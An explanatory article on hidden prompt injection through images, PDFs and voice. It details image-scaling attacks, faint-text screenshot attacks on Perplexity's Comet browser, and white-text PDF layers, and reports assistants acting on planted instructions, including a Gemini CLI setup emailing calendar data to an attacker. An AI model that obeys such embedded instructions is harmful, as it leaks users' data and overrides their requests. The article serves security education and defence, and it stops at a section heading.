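# Covert instruction channels in the image, document and voice features of AI assistants

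## How can an ordinary image or voice feature carry an attacker's instructions?

A multimodal assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI assistant that takes in images, documents, video or sound as well as typed text. People photograph a menu and ask for a translation, attach a lease and ask about the notice period, or speak instead of typing. Many assistants can also make tool calls, which are actions carried out through other software, such as sending an email or reading a calendar.

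Image and voice features let in material that the user did not write. A picture from a website or a voice note from a stranger may contain an instruction that the person uploading it never sees or hears, and the assistant may carry it out. A covert instruction channel is a path through a normal feature by which a third party's instructions reach the assistant without the user perceiving them. The ordinary-looking file is called the carrier, and the hidden instruction is called the payload. ("Covert channel" also has a narrower, formal meaning in computer security, which is not used here.) The attacker does not need a password or have to break into a server, and the software runs as designed throughout.

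### One photograph, from screen to reply

Suppose someone uploads a photo of a beach and types "Where is this?"

The app first copies the full image file, while the user sees a thumbnail. Live features take in more, since a voice mode records whatever is within range of the microphone and screen sharing captures every window in view, including those the user is ignoring.

The next step is preprocessing, which is everything the product does to the file before the model receives it. Software shrinks a large photo, extracts the text from a PDF, or converts a recording to a standard sampling rate. Some voice products also transcribe speech. The result, called the model input, can differ from what the user saw. Shrinking an image can alone reveal lettering that nobody could see at full size.

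The model calculates with lists of numbers, called vectors. Software splits typed text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. For pictures and sound, a separate network called the encoder produces vectors that the same model can use. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers train encoders so that a picture and a sentence describing it get vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, if a beach photo becomes (3, 4) and the words "a sandy beach" become (4, 3), their similarity is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, while an unrelated phrase at (4, −3) scores 0 against the photo. Real vectors are far longer, but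 the aim is still to give the model a picture's content in the same form as words.

The product then lines up the vectors from the question with the vectors from the photo, and the main part of the model, the decoder, takes the whole row:

output = decoder(text vectors ‖ image vectors)

The double bar means "placed end to end". If the question yields 5 vectors and the photo 256, the decoder gets a row of 261. The proportions vary widely between designs. In PandaGPT, one of the two open-source models that Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied, the encoder packs an entire picture or recording into a single vector, the size of one text token. Either way, a filter that screens the typed text covers only part of the row. *Walking the Embedding Space*, a 2026 paper on extracting stored data through images, notes that in its own setting, the instruction detectors now in use examine text but not the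 pixels of an accompanying image.

Finally, the model generates its output one token at a time. The app usually displays this output as a reply, but it can also be a request to run a tool. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, the model writes a message addressed to a tool, the application runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model runs again. This repeats until the model ends its turn. Users typically see only the messages that the product selects for display.

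### Why the model cannot reliably tell reading matter from orders

The decoder receives the user's question and the contents of the photo as a single sequence of vectors. Nothing in that sequence forces the model to treat one part as a request and another as only image content.

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent of the way databases separate commands from data, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it. The model follows the line instead of assessing it. SQL injection is a similar-looking attack on databases, in which someone types a fragment of a database command into, say, the surname field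 of a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the form's contents separately so that the database never interprets a surname as a command.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likens prompt injection to SQL injection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, since in both cases data and instructions share a channel. David C grants the resemblance but thinks the comparison misleads engineers into waiting for a patch. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. His view, which is an informed judgement about current models rather than a proof, is that designers can reduce the risk and limit the damage but should not expect to remove the flaw.

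Developers wrap each part of a conversation in markers that give its role (user, tool and so on) and train the model to rank the roles. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. It gives images, quoted text and tool results "No Authority" by default, even when the user attached them.

But the default needs exceptions, because someone who photographs a handwritten shopping list and says "order these" wants the assistant to act on it. A provider therefore cannot train the model to disregard every instruction in an image. The model also learns the ranking in training, and no separate mechanism inside it enforces that ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

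Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how closely models follow the role labels attached to text. They built probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal state which role it has assigned to a piece of text. When text written in the style of a user was labelled as tool output, the probes in four open models still gave it a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text. In another test, an agent summarised webpages containing a planted command to leak a file. The command stayed the same while the text around it varied. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2 percent of the time where the probes measured the least role confusion and 70 percent of the time where they measured the most. The wording, which an attacker chooses, had a greater effect than the label, which the provider controls.

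Most of the models that Ye and colleagues attacked resisted a plain planted command, complying in 0 to 2 percent of trials, but one small model complied in 26 percent. The researchers attribute the resistance to familiarity with well-known attacks, because the same command succeeded 56 to 70 percent of the time when they added text in a different style. They tested only written text, so the figures do not transfer directly to pictures. Pictures may be no easier to handle, though, because OpenAI's message format places an attached photo inside the user's own message, which gives it the user's role label.

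### Indirect prompt injection and the parties to it

In indirect prompt injection, an assistant follows instructions contained in material the user asked it to read. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the user wrote the hostile prompt, but an assistant that fetches webpages or opens emails takes in text from anyone who can add text to a page or send an email. Greshake and colleagues tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose browser sidebar could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page that the user could not see changed what the chatbot did.

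Greshake and colleagues' list of delivery routes is still useful. An attacker can leave a payload on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, email it to someone whose assistant processes the inbox, or trick people into pasting it in themselves. Greshake's team also said that a payload could be hidden in an image if the model accepts images, and they constructed an example.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying failure as an authority mismatch, in which content from a source with no right to direct the system influences it as though the source had that right. The paper distinguishes a user, an agent and an external source. For images and sound, it helps to divide the agent into product and model. The product determines how the file is preprocessed, which tools are connected and what appears on the screen. The model turns the resulting input into output.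 The attacker may control only a single file, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume. Their attacker neither sees nor controls the rest of the conversation, and the chatbot is unmodified and benign.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the target model. A white-box attack uses the model's internal parameters, which anyone can download if the model is open, while a black-box attack does not use them.

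People often confuse this with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get around a model's restrictions. The table uses NIST's terms for what each attacker needs.

| | Jailbreaking | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the hostile instruction | The user | A third party |
| What the attacker needs | Query access: the ability to send requests to the model | Resource control: the ability to alter something the model will take in |
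| What the attacker wants to override | The provider's limits on output | The user's own request |
| Who commonly suffers | People harmed by the forbidden output | The user |

Jailbreaking and prompt injection use overlapping techniques. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mention two other groups that were using altered images to jailbreak models at the same time, and a planted instruction can itself include a jailbreak. The defences overlap less. *Making MLLMs Blind* (2026) says that jailbreaking targets a model's safety filters, while prompt injection hijacks its ability to follow instructions. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may have no reason to refuse a planted one, because "send Thursday's appointments to this address" is an ordinary request except that an attacker made it.

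### How a user delivers the carrier to an offline assistant

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that even an assistant with no internet access is vulnerable, because the user can upload the attacker's file. An attacker can put a picture in a marketing email, attach a photo to a job application, send a voice message or post an eye-catching image on a website. Someone who finds it interesting or has to deal with it for work then uploads it and asks a question, using the feature as intended.

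Pasted text can carry an attacker's instructions in the same way. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which a website adds a prompt to whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor then pastes both into ChatGPT. In a similar worked example from OpenAI, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The last line of the pasted text is an instruction to search the user's email for sensitive data and forward it. OpenAI wants the assistant to write the summary, point out the odd line and ask whether the user meant it.

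An offline assistant can still do harm through what it tells the user. In one of the 2023 demonstrations, PandaGPT was asked to describe a doctored sound clip and replied with a phishing message. In others, an altered picture changed the rest of the conversation. LLaVA, the other model in the study, kept describing the photo correctly but also worked in the word "cow", as the attacker's instruction required. The effect lasted because the model's first reply contained the instruction, and a chatbot receives the earlier conversation again with each new question.

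These were white-box proofs of concept on two models that were small even then, and the researchers placed no limit on how much they altered a file. Black-box results on commercial models followed. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) embedded hard-to-notice instructions in ordinary photographs. Their best configuration reached up to 64 percent success on GPT-4-turbo, which is now an old model. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) attacked several closed commercial models with nearly imperceptible changes and report better results than earlier methods.

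### Four conditions for a covert instruction channel

A covert instruction channel exists only when all of the following hold:

1. Delivery: the carrier reaches the model with its payload intact.
2. Decoding: the model can extract the payload from the model input.
3. Obedience: the model treats the payload as an instruction rather than as content.
4. Concealment: the user does not perceive the payload.

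Suppose Nadia has an assistant that can read her calendar and send invitations. An attacker hijacks an acquaintance's account and uses it to send her a holiday photo of a harbour. She uploads the photo and asks which town it shows and whether she is free to go there in June. The photo contains a hidden instruction to add an outside address to all her appointments. If the attack succeeds, the assistant names the town and lists her free weekends, but it also shares her appointments with the attacker.

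The attack has no effect unless the payload reaches the assistant intact. Nadia might only look at the photo in her email, or she might upload it to an app that destroys the payload by cropping or compressing the image.

An attacker's instructions have no effect if the model cannot decode them from the image or audio. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote a prompt onto a picture or spoke it over a recording, LLaVA and PandaGPT did not respond to it. The models were protected because they decoded such input poorly, and this protection shrinks as models improve. An assistant that can read a faded street sign for its user can also read faint lettering that an attacker added to an image.

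The assistant may read the payload but not obey it. It then names the town, answers the question about June and perhaps mentions that the picture contains a request for access to her calendar. Role labels and training are meant to produce this behaviour.

Concealment fails if Nadia spots the writing across the harbour wall, wonders why a holiday photo would mention her appointments, and does not upload it. If she notices only after the invitations have gone out, the channel is no longer covert, but the stranger still has her diary. The 2023 attack on LLaVA and PandaGPT was not fully concealed, because the payload appeared in the chatbot's first reply, where the user could read it. Attackers are more likely to escape notice before the upload, since people seldom scrutinise the background text or fine detail of a picture, as *Making MLLMs Blind* observes.

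The conditions also help in interpreting published results. Suppose an attacker sends out 1,000 copies of Nadia's photo. Of these, 600 reach an assistant intact, the model decodes the payload in 300 cases and obeys it in 30, and in 24 of those the user notices nothing. Researchers who fed the 600 intact copies to the model themselves would report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the assistant follows the hidden instruction, of 30 in 600, or 5 percent. The covert channel worked for 24 of the 1,000 recipients, or 2.4 percent. Laboratory tests often skip the delivery step, and their success rates may include attacks that any user would have spotted.

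### The way in and the way out

Tools such as the calendar, which is not one of the four conditions, determine how much damage a payload can do once the channel is open. David C suggests that designers assume the worst case, which is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

To steal data, an attacker needs an outbound path as well as an inbound channel. The photo brings the instruction to the assistant, and in Nadia's case the invitation carries her diary out. An email or a web request would also work. OpenAI describes an assistant that is checking a user's eligibility for a tax credit and finds a page recommending a link with blanks for the user's social security number and income. If the assistant fills in the blanks and opens the link, the numbers go to whoever runs the site, and the user may see only that the assistant visited a page. Greshake and colleagues describe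 a route that needs no tool, in which the compromised chatbot persuades the user to hand over the information.

The two paths need separate defences. If Nadia's provider blocks invitations to unknown addresses and stops the assistant from opening links that contain personal data, her diary becomes much harder to steal through a photo or anything else the assistant reads. But the photo can still make the assistant tell her she is busy in June when she is free, recommend a fraudulent booking site, or delete an appointment. NIST sorts the harms of indirect injection into loss of availability, integrity and privacy, and only loss of privacy depends on a way to send data out.

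## How can resizing a picture reveal text the user never saw?

A phone photo may be 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, or 12 million pixels. Products that accept large images often shrink them before passing them to the model, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*. Smaller images take less computing power to process. Older image-recognition networks also required a fixed size. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of VGG19, a standard research network that accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels, so software has to reduce the 12 million pixels to about 50,000. Today's models are more flexible, but the software around them may still limit image size.

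Shrinking a picture can reveal hidden text because some resizing methods use only a small share of the original's pixels. An attacker who controls those pixels can make text appear in the smaller version that the model receives. The user sees the original, which is made up almost entirely of other pixels.

### Sampling and aliasing

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, from 0 for black to 255 for white. To shrink it, software calculates each pixel of a smaller grid from the pixels of the original. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour reduction, copies pixels at regular intervals and ignores the rest. This is called sampling, and engineers digitise sound in the same way.

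Samples describe a picture well if its brightness changes slowly from one sample to the next. Under the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal, so stripes that repeat every 4 pixels need at least one sample every 2 pixels. With fewer samples, several different patterns fit the same values, and the resized copy may show a pattern that is not in the original. This effect, called aliasing, causes the false ripples that sometimes appear on a striped shirt on television.

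Take a single row of 12 pixels:

0 255 255 255 0 255 255 255 0 255 255 255

Keeping every fourth pixel, starting with the first, gives 0 0 0, which is solid black, although three-quarters of the row is white. Starting with the second pixel gives 255 255 255, solid white. Accidental aliasing usually only makes a picture ugly. Quiring and colleagues describe image-scaling attacks as "targeted aliasing", in which an attacker arranges the original so that the sampled pixels form a picture of the attacker's choice.

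### A white picture that shrinks to black

When nearest-neighbour reduction shrinks a white picture of 16 by 16 pixels to 4 by 4, it divides the picture into blocks of 4 by 4 and keeps one pixel from each. Those 16 pixels, 6.25 percent of the original 256, determine the whole result.

Suppose someone turns just those 16 pixels black. The average brightness of the original is then

(240 × 255 + 16 × 0) / 256 ≈ 239

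out of 255. From a normal viewing distance it looks almost white, perhaps with a faint grain. The reduced picture has a brightness of 0 everywhere, because none of the 240 white pixels contributed to it. If only some of the 16 were black, the reduced picture would show a black shape on white. Four by four pixels is too small for lettering, but a reduced copy 1,000 pixels wide has room for several sentences.

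The attacker chooses the size of the original, and a larger one hides the change better because the share of pixels that affect the smaller picture falls with the square of the reduction. When software shrinks a picture by a factor of 8 in each direction, it keeps 1 pixel in 64, and the doctored original has an average brightness of 251 out of 255.

The trick is also fragile, because resizing the picture on its way to the assistant can spoil the pattern. Suppose a messaging app first shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 pixels by averaging each 2 by 2 group. Every black pixel merges with three white neighbours into a light grey of about 191, so the later reduction to 4 by 4 cannot produce anything darker. Such a carrier can therefore fail delivery, one of the four conditions for a covert channel, even though the user receives a picture that looks normal.

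### Why averaging weakens the effect

Nearest-neighbour reduction is the extreme case. Bilinear reduction calculates each new pixel from a window of up to 2 by 2 original pixels, and bicubic reduction uses 4 by 4. Both give the most weight to the pixels nearest the centre of the window. Quiring and colleagues derived an upper limit on the share of the original that can affect the result. For an equal reduction in both directions it is

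share ≤ (window width / reduction factor)²

The formula can give more than 1 where windows overlap, which means that some pixels count more than once.

| Method | Window width in pixels | Largest share used, shrinking by 4 | Largest share used, shrinking by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1.56% |
| Bilinear, fixed window | 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Bicubic, fixed window | 4 | 100% | 25% |
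| Averaging over the whole block | Same as the reduction factor | 100% | 100% |

Even bicubic reduction, if its window is fixed, ignores most of a large enough original. Averaging over the whole block, known as area scaling, counts every pixel equally however large the original is. In the toy case, each block has 15 white pixels and 1 black one, so each pixel of the reduced picture is 239, the same pale grey that the user sees. To turn a block mid-grey, about 128, an attacker would have to blacken half its pixels, and the user would then see grey as well. Averaging takes longer because it reads every pixel, and its equal weights can blur detail that the model needs.

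Quiring and colleagues made pictures that each shrank to a different picture, showed them to 36 people, and asked which kinds of object they could see. With two common software libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the manipulations once the original was more than five times the size of the reduced copy. With a third library, Pillow, they spotted the hidden picture every time under both bilinear and bicubic reduction, because Pillow widens the window of pixels it combines as the reduction grows. So two products may both use "bilinear" resizing while only one is exposed. The participants were looking for whole objects rather than lines of text, so the threshold of five may not hold for hidden text.

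### From image classifiers to assistants

Xiao, Chen and colleagues introduced the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). In one of their examples, a picture of sheep becomes a picture of a wolf when shrunk. The security blog Bentham's Gaze reproduced this example in *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (2021). *Seeing is Not Believing* reports that the attack also misled commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though those companies kept the details of their resizing hidden.

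A year later Quiring and colleagues found that the attack works because shrinking an image uses only some of its pixels. Their repair first replaces each of those pixels with a value calculated from its neighbours, and they reported that this stopped every variant of the attack. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* later found that most such defences fail if the attacker also exploits weaknesses in the network that receives the reduced image. Detection looks more promising. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) reliably detected attacks that replace the entire reduced image, even when the attacker knew about the detector.

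All this was laboratory work. Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said in a TU Braunschweig press release (August 2020) that nobody had yet reported a real attack. The targets were classifiers, which return a label such as "sheep", so the worst result was a wrong label or a corrupted set of training images. An assistant, however, can read a sentence in the reduced image and act on it. The same technique works against assistants because it targets the resizing software and requires no access to the model's parameters.

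### The Trail of Bits demonstration

In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits used the old image-scaling attack against AI assistants. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes how the firm stole a user's calendar data through Gemini CLI, a Google program for using Gemini by typing commands in a terminal. The researchers had connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links apps such as email and calendars. The connection ran through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an assistant under a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

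In the demonstration, the user uploads an ordinary-looking image. Gemini CLI shows no preview, so the user never sees the reduced copy that goes to the model. That copy contains legible instructions, which the model follows by making tool calls through Zapier that email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The user is not asked to confirm the calls.

Gemini CLI did not ask the user for approval because Trail of Bits used the default configuration for the Zapier server, which turned on an option named "trust" in Gemini CLI's settings file. With that option on, Gemini CLI approves every tool call to the server automatically.

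The researchers also got image-scaling attacks to work on:

- Gemini's web interface
- the Gemini API, which developers use to connect their own software to the model, reached here through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers, running Gemini
- Genspark, an AI product from another company.

Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size original of an uploaded image, while the model received a reduced copy. Even a developer who checked the display carefully before submitting would have been looking at the wrong image. Gemini CLI showed no image, so it did not give users this false reassurance.

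Trail of Bits gives no success rates and describes a theft from start to finish only for Gemini CLI. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack works on real products, with the resizing they actually use, but not how often it works. In a Black Hat Europe talk, also titled *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the researchers went on to cover other kinds of preprocessing, including changes that products make to audio.

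### How much of the harm came from the resizing?

If the user had left confirmations on, the payload would still have reached the model, and the model might still have tried to read the calendar, but Gemini CLI would have asked the user first. Someone who had only uploaded a picture would have had good reason to question a request to read their calendar through Zapier. Some people would have approved it anyway, but the theft would then have required a mistake by the user, which it didn't in the demonstration.

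If automatic approval had stayed on but the product had not resized the image, the attacker would have needed another way to deliver the instructions, such as a webpage or an email. The same tool calls would still have run without confirmation. Trail of Bits describes the attack as one of many on coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, in which researchers had already stolen data or run their own code through other weaknesses.

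The automatic approval therefore accounts for most of the damage, and the resizing for most of the concealment. This is a judgement about one demonstration rather than a measurement, because Trail of Bits did not report testing these combinations. The firm's recommendations are consistent with this judgement. It suggests avoiding resizing or showing users the reduced image, but it considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's explicit agreement before text inside an image can start a sensitive tool call.

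Hiding the instruction through resizing matters more when the assistant has no tools and the harm comes from the reply itself. There is no confirmation step to stop the attack, but a user who could see the instruction would probably not trust the answer.

### What the vendors changed

Neither Trail of Bits nor SecurityWeek reports a reply from Google, Zapier or Genspark. Trail of Bits lists the work among its 2025 disclosures, naming Google Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark as the products involved, but mentions no fix there either.

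The setting that let the data out was Zapier's default, not Google's. In the current documentation for Gemini CLI, "trust" is off unless someone turns it on, and Google advises using it only for servers that the user completely controls. Zapier is an outside company, so its default configuration, as Trail of Bits found it, went against that advice. The confirmation step also predates the demonstration, since the code history of Gemini CLI (2025) includes a change dated 30 May 2025 that deals with confirming tool calls to untrusted servers.

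When Gemini CLI does prompt for confirmation, the user can approve the tool call once, cancel it, or always allow that tool or the whole server. Always allowing the whole server exposes the user to much the same risk as the Zapier configuration.

Google now also describes a Gemini CLI feature, *Trusted Folders*, that restricts what the program does in folders the user has not marked as trusted. In those folders, Gemini CLI asks before running any tool, even if the user has turned on automatic approval everywhere else, and it does not connect to MCP servers. This would have stopped the calendar theft in an untrusted folder, but all functions return once the user trusts the folder. Google does not present the feature as a response to Trail of Bits. Neither control changes how a product shrinks an image, and neither lets the user see the reduced copy.

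### Later measurements

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) tested scaling attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, adjusting each image according to the model's responses. Their abstract gives a success rate of 84.5 percent, but their tables give 87 percent for one search method and 91 percent for another. The evidence is weak because they used only one model and 20 images. Their success rates are also identical to the rates at which the model gave an unintended classification or response, so a picture that merely confused the model could have counted as a success. They judged how well the changes were hidden by calculating pixel differences, without showing the images to anyone.

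In a larger study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) made 300 images of 512 by 512 pixels and gave them to the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash, both at full size and after shrinking. They asked each model to describe the image and any text in it. An image counted as a success if the model missed the hidden instruction at full size but reported it in the smaller version.

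| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The effect is strong only at the smallest size, 64 by 64 pixels, which the researchers call a stress test. Images that small would be of little use in a product that people rely on to read menus and leases. Zhao and colleagues also did the shrinking themselves, so the table does not show what happens when someone uploads one of the images to a commercial app.

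These images also hide text differently from the toy picture. They show scenes full of fine texture, such as foliage or woven fabric, and shrinking them removes the fine detail and makes the letters easier to read. Averaging should not help much against this, because it preserves the broad pattern of light and dark that forms the letters. In a separate test on a small open model, area scaling reduced the attack success rate only from 68 to 67 percent. A detector that compared the text found at several sizes did better, cutting success from 61.4 to 24.3 percent on a set of 70 images.

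The same property may make the letters easier for people to find, since a small thumbnail could also reveal them to the user. Zhao and colleagues did not test this. They defined concealment by what the models reported at full size and made no claim about human viewers.

Finally, Zhao and colleagues placed the images on webpages and ran two AI agents on those pages. The Gemini-3-Flash agent noticed the hidden instruction in 67.67 percent of cases, against 37.33 percent for a baseline. It took an action that served the attacker in only 12 of 300 cases (4 percent), compared with 7 for the baseline. The GPT-4o agent noticed the instruction in 30.33 percent of cases and took such an action in 11 of 300, compared with 5 for the baseline. With so few cases, the difference in actions could be partly chance, and Zhao and colleagues do not regard the result as reliable hijacking.

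## How can text sit in a picture or document without the reader noticing it?

Some payloads become visible only when the picture is resized. Others are ordinary text from the start, and people miss them for one of three reasons. The text may appear on screen but be too faint to notice without looking closely, it may be in the file but not displayed, or it may be legible in a file that nobody opens.

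### Text too faint to notice

Suppose a greyscale picture has a white background, 255, and lettering at 250. Web designers measure legibility with a contrast ratio:

contrast = (luminance of lighter colour + 0.05) / (luminance of darker colour + 0.05)

Text can go unnoticed when its color nearly matches the background. The contrast ratio between two colors is calculated by adding 0.05 to the luminance of each and dividing the larger sum by the smaller. Luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, so black text on white has a ratio of 1.05 / 0.05 = 21. Web accessibility guidelines recommend at least 4.5 for ordinary text. Lettering with a gray value of 250 out of 255 has a luminance of about 0.96, so its ratio on white is 1.05 / 1.01, or roughly 1.04, and most people would take the picture for a blank sheet.

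Software can distinguish letters with a pixel value of 250 from a background of 255. A program that stretched this range over the whole scale, turning 250 into 0 and leaving 255 unchanged, would produce black letters on white. A model's encoder does not do exactly that, but it calculates from the same numbers and can detect a difference that a person misses.

The letters must differ slightly from the background, because if both have a pixel value of 255, the picture contains no letters. An attacker needs lettering that is too faint for people to notice but strong enough for the model to read, even after compression.

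Colour can also help hide text. The eye picks out fine detail mainly from differences in brightness, so pale blue letters on a yellow background can be hard to read even though the colours are quite different.

An image that looks blank can contain text that a chatbot reads, a trick almost as old as chatbots' image features. Vivian (2026), in the Chinese-language tutorial *AI 黑魔法（10）：圖片也能下咒，多模態注入攻擊（重啟）*, recounts how the prompt engineer Riley Goodside gave a model an apparently blank white image in October 2023. The image contained hidden instructions to say that the model did not know what the text was and to mention a 10 percent discount at the cosmetics chain Sephora, and the model followed them.

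### A screenshot in the Comet browser

Comet is a web browser from the company Perplexity with a built-in assistant that can open pages and act on them. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, described an attack on it that used faint text. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They break the attack into four steps:

1. The attacker puts instructions on a webpage in a form that people can hardly see. In Brave's test, this was an image with faint light blue text on yellow.
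2. The user takes a screenshot of the page and asks the assistant about it.
3. Software extracts the text from the screenshot and passes it to the model without separating it from the user's question.
4. The model follows the instructions, using the browser's tools.

Willison's blog note *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes a demonstration in which a page displays a yellow wall with shuttered windows and the user asks who the author is. Hidden text contains instructions for the assistant to find the user's email address on their Perplexity account page, then open an outside web address with the email address added to it. The assistant does this, which sends the email address to the attacker.

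Chaikin and Sahib think Comet may have used optical character recognition (OCR) in the third step, but they could not tell because Comet's code is not public. OCR software converts pictures of text into typed text. If Comet used it, Perplexity could have screened the payload as typed text before it reached the model, but there was no typed text to screen if the model read the pixels itself.

Brave found the problem and reported it to Perplexity on 1 October 2025, gave notice on 2 October that it would publish, and released the details on 21 October. Willison pointed out that Brave's post does not make clear whether Perplexity had fixed the flaw. The post describes a single demonstration, which shows that the attack worked on a released product, but it gives no success rate.

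### How faint can the text be?

Nagaraja and colleagues tested this trade-off in a March 2026 study. They took photographs from COCO, a standard research collection of everyday scenes, and added an instruction to output a chosen phrase instead of describing the picture. They tried 12 wordings. When the instruction was in bright purple letters across the middle of the picture, GPT-4-turbo followed it in 73 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the wording.

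The researchers then tried to hide one of the most reliable wordings in photographs. Their software divided each photograph into regions and favoured large, plain ones, such as pavement or water, where faint letters would be easiest for the model to read. They compared three ways of matching the letters to the background.

| Colour of the lettering | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| Bright purple, plainly visible | 100% |
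| One colour for all the text, close to the average of the region behind it | 64% |
| A separate colour for each letter, close to the patch behind it | 25% |
| Each pixel blended with the pixel behind it | 10% |

The more closely the text matched the background, the less often the attack worked. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the low score for pixel blending to the model often failing to detect the text at all. Even in bright purple, the smallest lettering in a separate test never worked, while the largest worked in 303 of 800 attempts.

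The attack's success depended on the wording of the hidden text as well as its legibility. Adding a phrase about the objects in the photograph raised the success rate from 41 to 64 percent, with the text's colour and position unchanged. In some of the failed trials, the model had probably read the shorter version without following it.

The 64 percent figure is for success "under stealth constraints", but these constraints describe how the researchers coloured the text. They did not test whether people noticed it. They judged stealth by how close the letters were to the background colour, and they also name mean squared error as a measure of distortion, without giving any values for it. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the original pixels and the altered ones:

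error = (sum of squared differences) / (number of pixels)

Even if values were given, mean squared error would be a weak guide to what people see. Suppose lettering covers 1 percent of a picture and differs from the background by 30 brightness levels. The error is 0.01 × 30² = 9. Brightening the entire picture by 3 levels gives the same error, 3² = 9. Some people could read the lettering, though few would notice the brightening.

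The result is hard to apply to current assistants for two reasons. GPT-4-turbo is several generations old, and newer models may be better both at reading faint text and at refusing planted instructions. The researchers also sent each photograph without a question from a user. In ordinary use, the model would also receive a request such as "Where is this?" and might answer that instead of following the hidden instruction.

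### The two layers of a PDF

A PDF file contains instructions for drawing each page, including which characters to place where and in what font and colour. Software can also extract the text without drawing anything, which is how search, copying and screen readers work. The extracted text usually matches what the page shows, but the format does not require it to.

In a scanned letter, the hidden text can differ harmlessly from the visible page. The visible page is a photograph, and the scanning software adds an invisible layer of recognised text so that people can search it. If the software misreads a word, the error appears only in the invisible layer.

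An attacker can deliberately make the text a reader sees differ from the text a model receives. For example, a lease could show the line "Notice period: two months" in black, with a second line below it in white. The reader sees the first line and a little empty space. A program that extracts the characters and discards their colour returns both lines as plain text, so the model receives the second line without the colour that hid it from the reader.

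White text in a PDF can match the page exactly and still be extracted, because the file stores letters rather than pixels. If the product converts the page to a picture, letters in exactly the background colour disappear. Whether the hidden text reaches the model therefore depends on how the product processes the file. Vivian explains that some products extract the text of a PDF, some use OCR, and some send the model both the page image and the recognised text. Users typically can't tell which method a product uses.

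### The sixth problem on a five-problem quiz

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tried this on two assistants in November 2026. He prepared two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page. Each had five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The text layer of the second version also contained a sixth problem:

t² − 11t + 24 = 0

Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, in a fresh session. He asked for a complete worked answer sheet and did not mention hidden text. Both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge on the ordinary quiz. On the altered quiz, they also solved the sixth problem, factoring it as (t − 3)(t − 8) = 0 to get t = 3 or t = 8.

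The text layer also contained an instruction for any AI solving the quiz to identify its provider and version, a request for a cryptographic signature, and text meant to get a phrase from the film *The Shining* into the answers. Neither assistant visibly complied with any of these. The file stored two of the visible questions in reverse order, but both assistants answered them in the order shown on the page.

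The assistants ignored the text openly addressed to an AI but accepted the text that looked like part of the job. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI as content rather than instructions, and then solved the hidden problem. Howard worries that a document can add to the task without containing anything that sounds like an order. An extra equation is harmless, but an assistant could also accept an extra item on a list of bills to pay.

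What the assistants did was arguably reasonable, because the user had asked for a complete answer sheet and a fault in the file might have left a problem off the page. Both assistants noted that the sixth problem was not on the visible page, so the channel would have stayed covert only until the user read the answers.

Howard's experiment was very small, with one run for each assistant on each version of the quiz, and he could not control how either product processed the PDF. His result shows that this behaviour occurs in recent assistants, but he does not estimate how often.

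### Legible text that nobody reads

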